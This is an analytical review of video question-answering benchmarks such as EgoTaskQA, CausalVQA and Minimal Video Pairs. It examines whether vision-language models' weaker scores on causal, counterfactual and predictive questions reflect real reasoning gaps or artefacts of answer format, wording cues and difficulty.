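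But Aloe also got only 54.3% of the descriptive questions right, so many of its errors may have started with failing to infer mass and charge. A modular system that learned these properties from labels scored 29.1% on the counterfactual questions. Even when Chen, Yi and colleagues gave that system the true properties, it reached only 35.3%, which again suggests that predicting motion was the weak part. Both systems were trained on scenes with three to five objects, and their accuracy dropped sharply on scenes with six to eight.

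Changing the language had an even larger effect. Mao and colleagues kept CLEVRER's videos but had people describe the events and judge their causes. Aloe, trained on the original questions, scored 96.0% on CLEVRER's explanatory questions but 26.9% on the new ones, slightly below the 30.1% from always giving the most common answer. People scored 71.4%. The drop may not reflect causal reasoning alone, because much of the vocabulary was new to the model and people's idea of responsibility differs from CLEVRER's rule. Systems with a causal module also dropped sharply, NS-DR from 79.6% to 32.0% and VRDP from 91.9% to 31.6%.

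Patel, Gokhale and colleagues (2022) used a third simulator in *CRIPP-VQA* to make videos of collisions between objects of different mass, with textures, shadows and reflections. Aloe's perception module, MONet, could not separate the objects, and Aloe judged only about 52% of counterfactual options correctly, when guessing gives 50%. After they replaced MONet with a standard object detector and took the word vectors from a pretrained language model, the counterfactual score rose to 63.2% per option and the descriptive score reached 71.0%. People scored 78.9% on counterfactual questions and 90.0% on descriptive ones.

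The improved version still had trouble with chains of events. On questions about removing an object, it recognised 90.5% of the first collisions but only 62.5% of the later ones. Patel and colleagues also changed the physics of the test videos by taking away friction, raising the starting speed or setting two objects in motion instead of one. Accuracy then fell close to chance on the removal questions but hardly changed on questions about adding an object. Removal is the only kind of change that CLEVRER asks about, so the drop casts doubt on how far an ability learned from CLEVRER would carry over to a surface with different friction.

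*Compositional Physical Reasoning of Objects and Events from Videos* (2024) also tests Aloe on filmed objects, extending ComPhy with 492 slow-motion videos of real blocks, some of them magnetic. After further training on part of these videos, Aloe scored 60.8% on descriptive questions and 28.7% on counterfactual ones. On the counterfactual questions, a blind baseline scored 32.2% and people scored 88.9%. The whole collection has only 134 counterfactual questions, so the difference between Aloe and the blind baseline means little, but both scored far below people. Aloe had only 60 sets of four videos for this training, compared with 10,000 videos in CLEVRER, so its low score may reflect a shortage of examples as much as the move from computer-drawn objects to real ones.

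## EgoTaskQA: household actions and object states (2022)

EgoTaskQA applies CLEVRER's four types of question to real video of people doing household tasks. Jia and colleagues divided footage from LEMMA, a collection of egocentric recordings from kitchens and living rooms, into about 2,000 clips of around 25 seconds, with five actions per clip on average. The people in the recordings work alone or with a helper on tasks such as making juice or cereal.

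CLEVRER's simulator supplies a complete list of events, but people had to write the list for LEMMA. Paid online workers recorded the state of the objects involved before and after each of some 10,000 actions. They used 14 attributes, such as emptiness, cleanliness and shape, and 48 relationships, such as one object being on top of another. Software then used these records to fill in question templates, producing 368,000 questions. For predictive questions, the software withheld the three actions that followed the clip.

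Jia and colleagues kept 40,000 of the questions, chosen so that guessing common answers would not score well. Within each narrow type of question, "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, and the most common fifth of the open answers account for at most a third of the questions. Of the 40,000, about 21,000 are descriptive, 9,000 explanatory, 6,000 counterfactual and 4,000 predictive. Roughly a third are yes/no questions, and the rest require naming an object, a state or an action.

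In *Supplementary Material for EgoTaskQA*, Jia, Lei and colleagues list the question templates with the programs that compute the answers. Some descriptive and explanatory templates hardly differ. One descriptive template asks for an object's state after an action, and one explanatory template asks how the action would change the object's state, but the same program answers both by looking up the recorded state. A wrong answer to an explanatory question in EgoTaskQA therefore does not always mean that the model failed to find a cause, although other explanatory questions do use the dependencies between actions.

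### From object states to a counterfactual question

The software checks for dependency one object and one attribute at a time. Let *b*₁ and *a*₁ be the attribute's values before and after the first action, and *b*₂ and *a*₂ its values before and after the second. The second action depends on the first if

*b*₁ ≠ *a*₁, *a*₁ = *b*₂ and *b*₂ ≠ *a*₂.

The first action must change the attribute, the new value must still hold when the second action begins, and the second action must change it again.

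Suppose the person with the camera takes a cup out of the microwave, pours milk into it and hands it to somebody else, who drinks the milk. The first person then turns off the television. In simplified form, the workers' records would look like this:

| Action | Attribute changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take cup from microwave | Cup's position | In the microwave | In the hand |
| Pour milk into cup | Cup's emptiness | Empty | Full |
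| Hand cup over | Cup's position | In the hand | With the other person |
| Drink from cup | Cup's emptiness | Full | Empty |
| Turn off television | Television's power | On | Off |

Handing the cup over depends on taking it out of the microwave, because both actions change the cup's position and the second starts where the first left it. Drinking depends on pouring in the same way. To build a dependency tree, the software starts from one action, adds the actions that depend on it, then adds whatever depends on those. If the other person later put the cup in the sink, that action would go below handing it over in the tree.

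For a counterfactual question, the software deletes an action and marks the actions that depend on it as impossible. A question might be whether the person could hand something to the other person without having taken something from the microwave, and the answer would be no. For turning off the television, the answer would be yes, because neither action depends on the other.

The rule leaves out many ordinary preconditions. A person has to open a microwave before taking a cup out of it, but taking the cup out does not change whether the door is open, so the third condition fails. Jia and colleagues label such pairs "related" because they cannot tell from their records whether the link is causal, and they generate no dependency questions from these pairs. Pouring milk into the cup and handing the cup over are also only "related". The rule also does not account for substitutes, although a person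 who had not taken this cup might well have used another.

To answer these questions, a model has to recognise the actions and know what they do to objects, but it does not have to predict exactly how anything moves. Small errors in predicted motion caused many of the failures on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, but such errors cannot explain wrong answers here.

### Scores by question type

Jia and colleagues trained six video models on the benchmark's questions. Each model chose its answer from a list of all the answers in the dataset. HCRN, which combines information about appearance and motion from eight segments of the clip, scored highest overall, with 42.2%. The table gives the scores, in per cent, of three of the six models and two blind baselines, the language model BERT and a version of HCRN without video, both trained on the same questions. The first row shows the score for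 always giving the most frequent answer for that question type.

| Model | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 18.6 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 23.6 |
| BERT (blind) | 34.6 | 31.8 | 24.8 | 41.3 |
| HCRN without video (blind) | 33.6 | 30.6 | 24.3 | 40.4 |
| VisualBERT | 42.0 | 37.4 | 30.4 | 42.0 |
| ClipBERT | 38.5 | 42.4 | 31.5 | 46.8 |
| HCRN | 43.5 | 40.6 | 36.6 | 48.0 |
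| People | 88 | 74 | 88 | 80 |

Five of the six models, including HCRN, scored higher on counterfactual questions than on descriptive ones, and VisualBERT scored the same on both. HCRN was 45 points below people on descriptive questions, 33 below on explanatory questions and 32 below on counterfactual ones. Predictive questions were the only type on which HCRN did clearly worse than on descriptive ones, both in accuracy and relative to people (51 points below).

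The human figures are rough because each is based on only 50 questions, so the eight-point gap between people's descriptive and counterfactual scores could be chance. But a model score of 43.5% on descriptive questions would still be weak after any plausible correction to those figures. These models were weak on all four question types, so EgoTaskQA does not show the pattern CLEVRER found in MAC (V), which described the videos well but failed to explain them.

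The order of the four scores probably has more to do with answer format than with causes. Because "yes" and "no" are equally common, a program that always answers "yes" gets half of the yes/no questions right. Doubling the first row of the table therefore gives a rough estimate of the share of yes/no questions in each type: 47% of counterfactual questions, 37% of descriptive, 16% of explanatory and at most 3% of predictive. Across the whole benchmark, HCRN got 69.4% of yes/no questions and 30.2% of open questions right. If only format mattered, it would score about 49% on counterfactual, 45% on descriptive, 36% on explanatory and 31% on predictive questions. Its actual scores fall in the same order and are all within about five points of these figures. HCRN did slightly better on predictive and explanatory questions than their format would suggest.

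Perception was a large part of the difficulty. About 17,000 of the 40,000 questions are about actions, and HCRN got 14.9% of these right, compared with 15.7% for BERT, which had no video, and 70% for people. The video evidently did not help HCRN with these questions. Some of the errors may be near misses, because the model has to pick the exact phrase in the answer key. Still, a model that cannot name the action on screen will also fail to identify which action caused a change.

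### What the wording gives away

Much of the high counterfactual accuracy doesn't depend on video. BERT answered 41.3% of counterfactual questions correctly without any video, and VisualBERT, its counterpart with video, answered 42.0% correctly. On descriptive questions, VisualBERT scored 7 points higher than BERT.

The effect was even stronger for questions about changes of state. Using only text, BERT scored 69.9% on these, slightly more than VisualBERT (68.3%) or HCRN (67.4%) with video. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the link between verbs and properties, which a model can learn from the text of the training questions alone. Such associations may also help with counterfactual questions about whether an object will change state if the person does not perform some action. But BERT correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions about which object was involved, compared with 45.3% for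 HCRN, because the wording seldom reveals the object.

HCRN beat the better blind score by 8.9 points on descriptive questions, 8.8 on explanatory, 11.8 on predictive and 6.7 on counterfactual ones. It therefore gained least from watching the video on counterfactual questions, where its accuracy was highest, so its 48.0% on them is not evidence of skill in causal reasoning. After subtracting the blind scores, the gap between descriptive and causal questions is about two points for counterfactual questions, practically zero for explanatory ones, and reversed for predictive ones.

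In early experiments, Jia and colleagues found that naming the objects in a question helped models a good deal, and the benchmark's questions hide these names to varying degrees. For example, the LEMMA label "drinking cereal with cup" can become "drink something with cup" or "drink something with something". To measure the effect, they trained five of the models on questions with only the verb, with one object hidden, and with every object named. All five did better when the questions named more objects. Jia and colleagues conclude that models can learn much about tasks from text alone, since "cut" and "watermelon" together suggest that the watermelon ends up diced.

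This experiment is less conclusive than the blind one, because the models also had the video. Knowing that the person cut a watermelon makes it easier to find the right moment in a clip with several actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better use of the video, and the experiment cannot show how much.

### The indirect split

Jia and colleagues also divided the questions a second way, to make such associations less useful. In the normal split, training and test questions are a random mix. In the indirect split, the test questions refer to actions or objects by their place in the sequence, and the model needs several steps to answer. The training set contains direct questions and only the simplest indirect ones, such as what the person did first. In *DMC³*, Zou and colleagues (2025) reproduce an indirect counterfactual question that asks whether the milk will change its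 state if the person skips the action that follows opening the microwave. The model has to identify that action before it can work out the effect of skipping it.

The blind models lost much of their advantage on changes of state, where BERT fell from 69.9% to 55.3%. HCRN's overall score hardly changed, from 42.2% on the normal test to 41.6% on the indirect one, and PSAC, another of the six models, rose from 38.9% to 42.3%. These overall scores are misleading because the indirect test has a larger share of yes/no questions. Each overall score is an average of a model's scores on open and yes/no questions, and the three figures imply that yes/no questions make up about 31% of the normal test and 44% of the indirect one. HCRN did worse on both formats, falling from 30.2% to 27.8% on open questions and from 69.4% to 59.3% on yes/no questions. With the normal test's mix of questions, its overall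 score on the indirect test would have been about 37%.

ClipBERT fell furthest, from 39.9% to 24.1%, a relative loss of 39.6%. Its new score was well below the 31.8% that BERT achieved without video. ClipBERT was pretrained on large collections of images and text, which usually helps. Jia and colleagues suspect that it samples too little of each video to identify an action by its place in the sequence, and that what it learned in pretraining was hard to transfer to this domain.

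ClipBERT's drop may also be due to unstable training, which Jia and colleagues mention in their supplement. They lowered the learning rate to deal with numerical errors. ClipBERT scored 40.7% on yes/no questions, but a model that merely failed to follow indirect references should still get about half of these right by guessing. The drop is therefore poor evidence about ClipBERT's reasoning.

On the indirect split, HCRN correctly answered 42.0% of descriptive, 39.7% of explanatory, 46.3% of predictive and 43.6% of counterfactual questions. It beat the better blind model by 9 points on both descriptive and counterfactual questions, 12 on explanatory ones and 31 on predictive ones. Predictive questions were its strongest type on this split, although they were its weakest on the normal split. When the wording provided fewer clues to the answer, the video helped HCRN at least as much with causal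 questions as with descriptive ones.

### Models since 2022

Zou and colleagues compare several later models in the original answer format. EgoVLPv2 was first trained on a large collection of first-person videos with text descriptions. MFAS adds a way of selecting the relevant parts of each frame. DMC³, their own model, starts from EgoVLPv2's video encoder. The "counterfactual" in its full title refers to training examples altered by hiding the middle of the picture or swapping "before" for "after", not to counterfactual questions. Each table cell gives the figure for the normal split, then the one for the indirect split.

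| Model | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCRN | 43.5 / 42.0 | 40.6 / 39.7 | 36.6 / 46.3 | 48.0 / 43.6 |
| EgoVLPv2 | 52.2 / 45.8 | 42.4 / 39.1 | 41.4 / 43.7 | 48.2 / 38.9 |
| MFAS | 54.9 / 48.8 | 44.4 / 39.1 | 44.7 / 46.7 | 51.5 / 41.4 |
| DMC³ | 52.6 / 48.3 | 43.7 / 43.7 | 54.0 / 56.9 | 52.1 / 43.7 |

The usual gap, with descriptive accuracy above causal accuracy, opened up in these years. From HCRN to MFAS, descriptive accuracy on the normal split rose by 11 points, but explanatory and counterfactual accuracy rose by only about 4. On indirect counterfactual questions, DMC³ was no better in 2025 than HCRN had been in 2022. Predictive questions are an exception, since DMC³ answered them better than descriptive ones on both splits.

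This could be progress in description without progress in causal reasoning, or it could reflect the kind of answer the questions require. From HCRN to MFAS, accuracy on questions about objects rose from 45% to 70%. On questions about actions it rose only from 14.9% to 17.3%, and DMC³ scored 15.9%. In the templates, the questions whose answer is an object are descriptive or predictive, whereas many explanatory questions ask for an action. If models became much better at naming objects but hardly any better at naming actions, descriptive scores would pull ahead even if causal reasoning played no part.

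General VLMs are usually tested in a different format. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Exo2Ego*, turned EgoTaskQA into a multiple-choice benchmark because they found free answers from models without special training hard to grade. They kept each test question and its correct answer, and added the four wrong answers from the dataset whose wording was most similar. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, for which models had to choose from the whole list of answers. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless put both in one table, where the figures for EgoVLPv2 and MFAS match those in the original format, while the VLMs had only five options.

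Guessing is also easier than it would be with five plausible options. If Zhang and colleagues treated yes/no questions in the same way, at least three of the five options for these questions would be neither "yes" nor "no", and a model could rule them out. Chance accuracy would then be about 29% on the normal split and 33% on the indirect split, instead of 20%.

The new options can also change what a question tests. One example question asks what the person could still do without having poured something, and the options are to open, close, point to, turn off or turn on the microwave. In the original template, the question concerns the remaining actions in the video. The wrong options come from the whole dataset, so the clip may show only one of the five actions. A model could then answer correctly by recognising that action, without considering what depends on the pouring.

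In this format, Zhang and colleagues measured 51.9% on the normal split and 55.2% on the indirect split for Qwen2-VL, a freely downloadable VLM. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EgoThinker*, report one score per model: 57.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, 61.0% for InternVL2-8B and 64.4% for their own model, EgoThinker, which they built from Qwen2-VL. *Vinci2* (2026) reports 60.9% for EgoMemo, a system that stores and retrieves memories of long videos. All these scores are well above chance, but none of the three papers separates them by question type, so it is unknown whether these VLMs have a descriptive-causal gap on EgoTaskQA. Some newer first-person benchmarks, such as *EgoCoT-Bench* (2026), score predictive and causal questions separately.

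Pei and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL in stages to produce EgoThinker, testing it after each one. Training on questions about clips of up to ten seconds, mostly about visible objects and actions, raised its score from 57.7% to 61.6%. Questions about longer segments, including what happens next and why, raised it to 64.2%. Examples with written-out reasoning and training to locate hands, objects and moments then each added only 0.1 points. The order of the stages may have favoured the first one, and there were far fewer reasoning examples than ordinary questions. But the result suggests that Qwen2-VL had more to gain on this benchmark from practice with first-person video than from examples of step-by-step reasoning. *Vinci2* similarly argues that EgoMemo scored lower than EgoThinker because questions about actions and states in short clips favour looking at the video directly over retrieving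 memories of it.

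## CausalVQA: first-person video of sport, cooking and repair (2025)

Earlier tests on real video did little to stop models from using shortcuts. Foss and colleagues note that NExT-QA's questions are mostly about people's goals and that few are counterfactual. Piercy and colleagues found that a model scored well above chance on it without the video. *ACQUIRED* (Wu, Dou and colleagues, 2023) collected about 11,000 counterfactual questions on 3,700 videos and paid question writers a bonus whenever a text-only model got one wrong. But the models that received the video did no better than language-only models, and some did worse. One question asks what would happen if somebody left a cutting board flat on the counter. Most people know the right answer, that it would dry more slowly, without watching the video.

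Foss and colleagues built CausalVQA at Meta with more safeguards against such guessing. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) reported that models are increasingly able to answer questions about "what happened" but struggle with "what could have happened" and "what might happen next". The scores support this well for questions about what might happen next, but much less clearly for questions about what could have happened.

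### From 3,764 questions to 793

The videos come from EgoExo4D, a large collection of recordings of people doing skilled activities. Foss and colleagues picked 298 first-person videos, about 12 hours, in which the person has a clear goal and handles or moves past many objects. They left out activities such as solo dance and music practice. About 60% of the final questions are about sport (basketball, climbing and football), and most of the rest are about cooking and bicycle repair.

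Sixteen hired writers produced the questions. Three of them watched each video, and each wrote three to five questions with answers and marked the exact stretch of video needed to answer each one. They used no templates, unlike the software that generated the questions for CLEVRER and EgoTaskQA. This makes the questions more natural, but it was expensive, at $52 per clip, and it made questions that do not fit their label more likely.

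A VLM then wrote four wrong options for each question, which tended to be slight variations on one idea. For "Which way will the person turn next?", where the answer was "right", it offered combinations of left and right. One of these, right and then left, could also have counted as correct. Llama 3.1-70B, a language model, therefore rewrote the wrong options, and its replacements for this question included moving forward to kick the ball and jumping up to head it. This removed the ambiguity, but only two of the five options now describe a turn, so a model can rule out the other three without the video.

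Llama also paraphrased the wrong options to make the second version of each question. It then tried to answer both versions without the video, and Foss and colleagues removed the questions it got right both times, about 39% of the total. Human reviewers checked the rest for wrong answers, badly timed clips and questions that did not need the video, and removed another 53% of the items. They also corrected some of the wording. Foss and colleagues did not rerun the text-only filter afterwards, and they suspect that some of these corrections put hints back in. This may partly explain why another text-only model could still answer a quarter of the benchmark.

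In the last step, 273 people with no experience of the task answered the questions, with 15 for each version. Foss and colleagues dropped the 14% of items on which the most common answer did not match the answer key. This probably removed many errors from the key, but it also favours people in the comparison with models. Foss and colleagues used the same answers to select the questions and to measure human accuracy, so they dropped questions that most people got wrong even when the key was right. The text-only filter put models at a disadvantage by removing questions that a model answered easily.

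The benchmark has 793 questions, fewer than a quarter of the original set. Each has two versions, which makes 1,586 items. The 1,786 items reported in the paper's introduction also include both versions of 100 easy practice questions.

### The gap after allowing for difficulty

Foss and colleagues tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four freely downloadable models with seven or eight billion parameters. In the table, the models' scores are for both versions of a question, while the human scores are for single versions. The "causal" column combines the predictive, counterfactual, hypothetical and planning questions, which Foss and colleagues class as reasoning. The first two columns are in per cent and the last two in percentage points.

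| Model | Descriptive | Causal | Gap | Gap at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0 | 53.5 | 23 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 64.6 | 43.2 | 21 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 61.8 | 41.8 | 20 | 14 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 55.2 | 39.6 | 16 | 9 |
| PerceptionLM | 51.7 | 49.1 | 3 | −1 |
| InternVL2.5 | 48.3 | 47.1 | 1 | −4 |
| People | 90.6 | 81.4 | 9 | 0 |

The last column corrects for the causal questions being harder for people too. Foss and colleagues labelled a question easy if more than about 87% of people's answers to it were correct, medium if 70% to 87% were, and hard otherwise. Of the 288 descriptive questions, 226 are easy, compared with 228 of the 505 causal ones. Without the correction, a model equally good at both kinds of question would therefore still score lower on the causal ones.

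One can estimate what a model would have scored on descriptive questions if these had contained the same mix of easy, medium and hard questions as the causal ones (45%, 34% and 21%). Gemini got 81.0% of the easy descriptive questions right, 63.6% of the medium ones and 44.4% of the hard ones, which gives

0.45 × 81.0 + 0.34 × 63.6 + 0.21 × 44.4 ≈ 67.4.

Its causal score was 53.5%, so the gap shrinks from 23 points to 14. The sampling error on that figure is about 8 points either way, partly because there are only 18 hard descriptive questions, but the gap is still clearly above zero. (The human gap disappears almost by definition, since the difficulty labels come from people's own accuracy.)

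PerceptionLM and InternVL2.5 have practically no gap between their description and causal scores, with or without the correction, mainly because they were poor at description. Both did better than GPT-4o on the causal questions, although GPT-4o is much larger and described the videos much better. They still scored below Gemini on those questions, and more than 30 points below people.

The models that described the videos worst did not do worst on the causal questions, which is evidence against the idea that causal questions require everything descriptive questions do and something more. The two sets of questions seem to depend on partly different abilities, or on different details of the video. The number of frames may also have affected the scores, because the downloadable models received 16 frames per clip and the commercial ones only ten. But Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision scored below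 GPT-4o on the causal questions despite receiving 16 frames.

### Predictive questions account for most of the gap

The next table shows Gemini's results by question type, in per cent. It also gives Gemini's accuracy on single versions of the questions, for comparison with people. The blind model is Qwen2.5-72B.

| Question type | Pairs | Gemini, both versions | Blind, both versions | Gemini, single version | People, single version |
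|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 288 | 76.0 | 25.0 | 84.2 | 90.6 |
| Planning | 141 | 68.8 | 28.4 | 75.9 | 84.0 |
| Hypothetical | 67 | 52.2 | 25.4 | 66.4 | 75.9 |
| Counterfactual | 89 | 49.5 | 34.8 | 61.8 | 76.6 |
| Predictive | 208 | 45.2 | 18.8 | 57.2 | 83.5 |

On single versions of the questions, Gemini was 6 points behind people on descriptive questions, 8 on planning, about 10 on hypothetical, 15 on counterfactual and 26 on predictive ones. Even on the 110 easy predictive questions, people answered 94% correctly and Gemini 65%. On easy descriptive questions, the gap was only about 7 points.

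Applying the same correction for difficulty to each part of the causal score gives a similar result. Gemini's corrected gap is 24 points between descriptive and predictive questions, and 7 points between descriptive questions and the planning, hypothetical and counterfactual questions combined. The 7-point gap has a sampling error of about 10 points, so it could be zero. The corresponding gaps are 21 and 6 points for GPT-4o, and 21 and 8 for Qwen2.5-VL. For these three models, which described the videos best, most of the descriptive-causal gap on CausalVQA comes from difficulty predicting what happens next.

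Foss and colleagues conclude that Gemini did meaningfully worse than people on every question type and at every level of difficulty. This is true when Gemini has to answer both versions of a question correctly, but people never had to meet that requirement. When each version is scored separately, Gemini was slightly ahead of people on medium planning questions (79.8% against 78.5%) and on hard ones (62.5% against 60.3%). These leads are too small to mean much, but they do not fit the conclusion that Gemini was worse throughout.

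The small number of questions limits what one can say about the individual types. If *p* is a model's accuracy and *n* the number of questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This comes to 10 points either way for Gemini's score on the 89 counterfactual questions and 12 points for its score on the 67 hypothetical ones. Gemini's predictive, counterfactual and hypothetical scores range from 45% to 52%, so they cannot be reliably ranked. All six models scored between 43.8% and 49.5% on the counterfactual questions, although their descriptive scores differed by as much as 28 points.

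Foss and colleagues argue that using two versions of each question makes up for much of the benchmark's small size. A random guess among five options has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. When two independent guesses must both be right, this falls to √(0.04 × 0.96), or about 0.196. They compare this halving of the noise to making the test four times as large. But the calculation covers only luck in guessing. It assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, and it leaves out the possibility that another set of 89 counterfactual questions might have been easier or harder. The margins of 10 and 12 points are a better guide to how much the scores might change on new questions.

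### Why the predictive questions might be hard

The small number of frames is the obvious possible cause. In the longest clip, which lasted 289 seconds, Gemini's ten frames were about half a minute apart. Predicting which way a climber will move next depends on small hand movements just before the clip ends, and the frames can easily miss them.

But missing frames are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A separate group of 87 people, who saw only the last frame of each clip, answered 71.6% of predictive questions correctly, while Gemini, with ten frames, scored 57.2%. People can often tell from a single image what somebody is about to do, for example from the position of the hands and the direction of the camera. If the last of Gemini's ten frames came from near the end of the clip, Gemini had similar information but used it less well.

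Gemini may also have trouble judging direction. Both predictive questions that Foss and colleagues give as examples are about which way a person will move or turn. In egocentric video the camera turns with the person, so a model has to separate the camera's motion from all other motion and then distinguish left from right. A model that fails at this will get the prediction wrong even if it has learned what climbers and footballers tend to do. Two examples don't show how common such questions are in the benchmark, but they are a reason not to count every predictive error as an error about causes.

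The filtering may have lowered the models' scores further. Foss and colleagues removed the questions that Llama could answer from the text alone, which left those where the most natural guess tends to be wrong. Their blind model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered only 16 of the 110 easy predictive questions correctly in both versions. A VLM that relies on general expectations when it cannot make out what is happening will therefore score lower than it would on an unfiltered set. If models have the most trouble seeing what matters on predictive questions, the filter would exaggerate their weakness on those questions.

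Foss and colleagues also switched off Gemini's "thinking" mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, to measure what it can do without extra help. This is reasonable for comparing it with the other models, but it means the scores only cover answers given without that step. Planning and counterfactual questions often need several steps, so thinking mode might have improved Gemini's scores more on those than on descriptive questions.

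### Counterfactual questions about what is visible

Another problem is that the wording of a counterfactual question can let a model answer it without counterfactual reasoning. In one example that Foss and colleagues print, a basketball player is practising and the question is whether another ball would be available if the current one got away. The options place the spare ball in different spots, such as on a balcony, near the entrance or on a rack out of reach. Foss and colleagues note that the question requires recognising another object in the field of view. The model does not have to work out what would follow from losing the ball, because the answer would be the same if the question were simply where the other ball is.

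A similar hypothetical question asks whether enough of a drink's ingredient is left for another serving. People find it hard because they have to work out which drink it is and how much of the ingredient remains, but most of that difficulty is visual. An example in the instructions for Llama is closer to a real counterfactual. It asks what would happen if the person failed to extend their right foot, and the answer is that they could not return the ball through the yellow cones. To answer this, a model has to know the causal link between extending the foot and returning the ball.

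It is unclear how many of the 89 counterfactual questions resemble the one about the spare ball, but judging by the scores, the easy ones seem to differ from the rest. Gemini got 24 of the 28 easy counterfactual questions right in both versions, a higher rate than on easy descriptive questions. But the blind model got 15 of these 28 right, so a model can guess many of them from the wording. Gemini got 20 of the other 61 right, and the blind model got 16.

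With so few questions, the difference between 20 and 16 could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that Gemini used the video to answer the harder counterfactual questions. The questions were not impossible, since people answered single versions of these 61 questions correctly about 69% of the time, compared with about 48% for Gemini. The overall counterfactual score of 49.5% hides how little the video helped on these questions because it averages them with others that are often easy to guess.

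Gemini's weakest question type is predictive when it is compared with people, but counterfactual when it is compared with Qwen2.5-72B, the blind model, which answered without the video. Gemini beat the blind model by 51 points on descriptive questions, 40 on planning, 27 on hypothetical, 26 on predictive and only 15 on counterfactual ones. The comparison with the blind model is less clean because the two models have different general knowledge. A blind run of Gemini itself would have been more informative.

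### How much of the clip people and models need

The single-frame test also bears on the assumption that causal questions depend on following events over time. Foss and colleagues found that people who saw the whole clip scored 17 points higher on descriptive questions than people who saw only its last frame (90.6% against 73.8%). The gap was 12 or 13 points on predictive and planning questions, 7 on counterfactual questions and 5 on hypothetical ones. Seeing the earlier part of the video therefore helped people most with describing it and least with imagining alternatives.

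This makes sense for a question like the one about the spare ball, which a viewer can answer from any frame that shows the ball. Foss and colleagues' more general explanation is that the last frame of an everyday activity usually indicates what the person will do next, whatever happened earlier. Such regularities are hard to remove from real video. In CLEVRER, by contrast, one frame does not show how fast the objects are moving, and a question about an earlier collision may depend on events that left no trace in that frame.

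Models were much less able to use a single frame than people were. Qwen2.5-VL answered both versions of a question correctly 21.7% of the time from the last frame alone, compared with 49.1% from 16 frames. The additional frames raised its score by 40 points on descriptive questions and by 20 on causal ones. Its last-frame scores on the two types were about the same (21.5% and 21.8%), so its whole descriptive-causal gap comes from the additional frames helping more on descriptive questions.

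Qwen2.5-VL may have been unable to use the earlier events to work out causes, or those events may have contained less of what the causal questions required. The human results somewhat favour the second explanation, because people also gained less from the rest of the clip on causal questions. But people started from a much higher level, answering 70.9% of causal questions correctly from the last frame alone, compared with 64.5% for Gemini with ten frames (on single versions). On descriptive questions, Gemini did better than people, scoring 84.2% to their 73.8%.

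That comparison is probably the best evidence in CausalVQA of a real gap between people and Gemini, because it does not depend on the two-version scoring and the people saw less of the video than Gemini did. It does not show whether Gemini had trouble with causes or with picking out the relevant details in an image, since a person who sees a hand reaching for a hold on a climbing wall may be better than Gemini at both.

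### Newer models

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Meta keeps the correct answers to the 793 questions private, so researchers can get a score only by submitting a model's answers to Meta's *Leaderboard*. The leaderboard also covers Minimal Video Pairs and IntPhys 2, two tests of physical understanding.

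The chipmaker NVIDIA announced in *How Do You Teach an AI Model to Reason?* that its VLM Cosmos Reason had topped "the physical reasoning leaderboard on Hugging Face". This is presumably Meta's leaderboard, which is hosted on that site. The announcement gave no scores. Even a high overall score on CausalVQA would not show that the gap had narrowed, because descriptive questions make up 36% of the benchmark and a model could raise its score by improving on those alone.

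Training data may also affect newer models' scores on CausalVQA. *Cosmos-Reason2*, NVIDIA's April 2026 model card for a later version with 32 billion parameters, lists EgoExo4D, the collection that CausalVQA's clips come from, among the training datasets. If the training data include the same videos, the model may have been trained on footage of what happens after a clip ends, which is the answer to a predictive question. Even if they include only other videos from the collection, the model has been trained on the same activities, filmed in the same way.

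Such practice can raise scores considerably. On a test about collisions in driving video, Cosmos-Reason2 scored 72.1%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen3-VL, the model NVIDIA built it from. The average on a group of general benchmarks rose only from 73.1% to 75.9%. A similar jump on CausalVQA would be hard to interpret, because a model that had become familiar with climbing walls and basketball courts might predict the next move better without having improved at causal reasoning in general. The model card has no CausalVQA score, so it does not show whether such a jump occurred.

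It is therefore still unclear whether the gap has narrowed since June 2025. A convincing answer would require a recent model that was not trained on EgoExo4D, with separate scores for each question type and the same model's blind scores. The counterfactual questions would also need a larger test, because even if a new model scored 60% on the current 89, its margin of error would overlap with that of Gemini's 49.5%.

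## Minimal Video Pairs and IntPhys 2: is the perception itself sound? (2025)

The claim that models describe videos well but fail at causal questions assumes that they perceive what happens. Good scores on descriptive questions only partly support that assumption, because a causal question often depends on a brief detail, such as whether two objects touched. In June 2025, alongside CausalVQA, Meta released Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) and IntPhys 2, two benchmarks that test whether models detect such details.

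### Two videos, one question, opposite answers

*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) draws on nine existing video collections. These show people filmed from their own or someone else's point of view, robots handling objects, and scenes made to test intuitive physics, the everyday knowledge that objects do not vanish or pass through walls. The benchmark, MVP, has 55,000 multiple-choice questions. MatchLab's copy of the data, *mvpbench*, groups them into human-object interactions, robot-object interactions, intuitive physics and temporal reasoning.

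Minimal Video Pairs matches each video with a very similar one for which the same question has the opposite answer. According to Meta, the matching was automated. The benchmark excludes any question without such a pair. Some of the physics videos already came in suitable versions because IntPhys, one of the sources, shows each scene with a possible and an impossible outcome.

One common physics question is whether the final position of a ball is plausible. Suppose a ball falls towards a solid table in two clips, coming to rest on the table in the first and ending up on the floor underneath in the second. A model that recognises the ball, the table and the fall, but not where the ball stopped, has the same information about both clips, so it will give the same answer twice and get one wrong. An ordinary benchmark would give it half the marks, but it gets none in MVP, because Krojer and colleagues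 give credit only when both answers are right.

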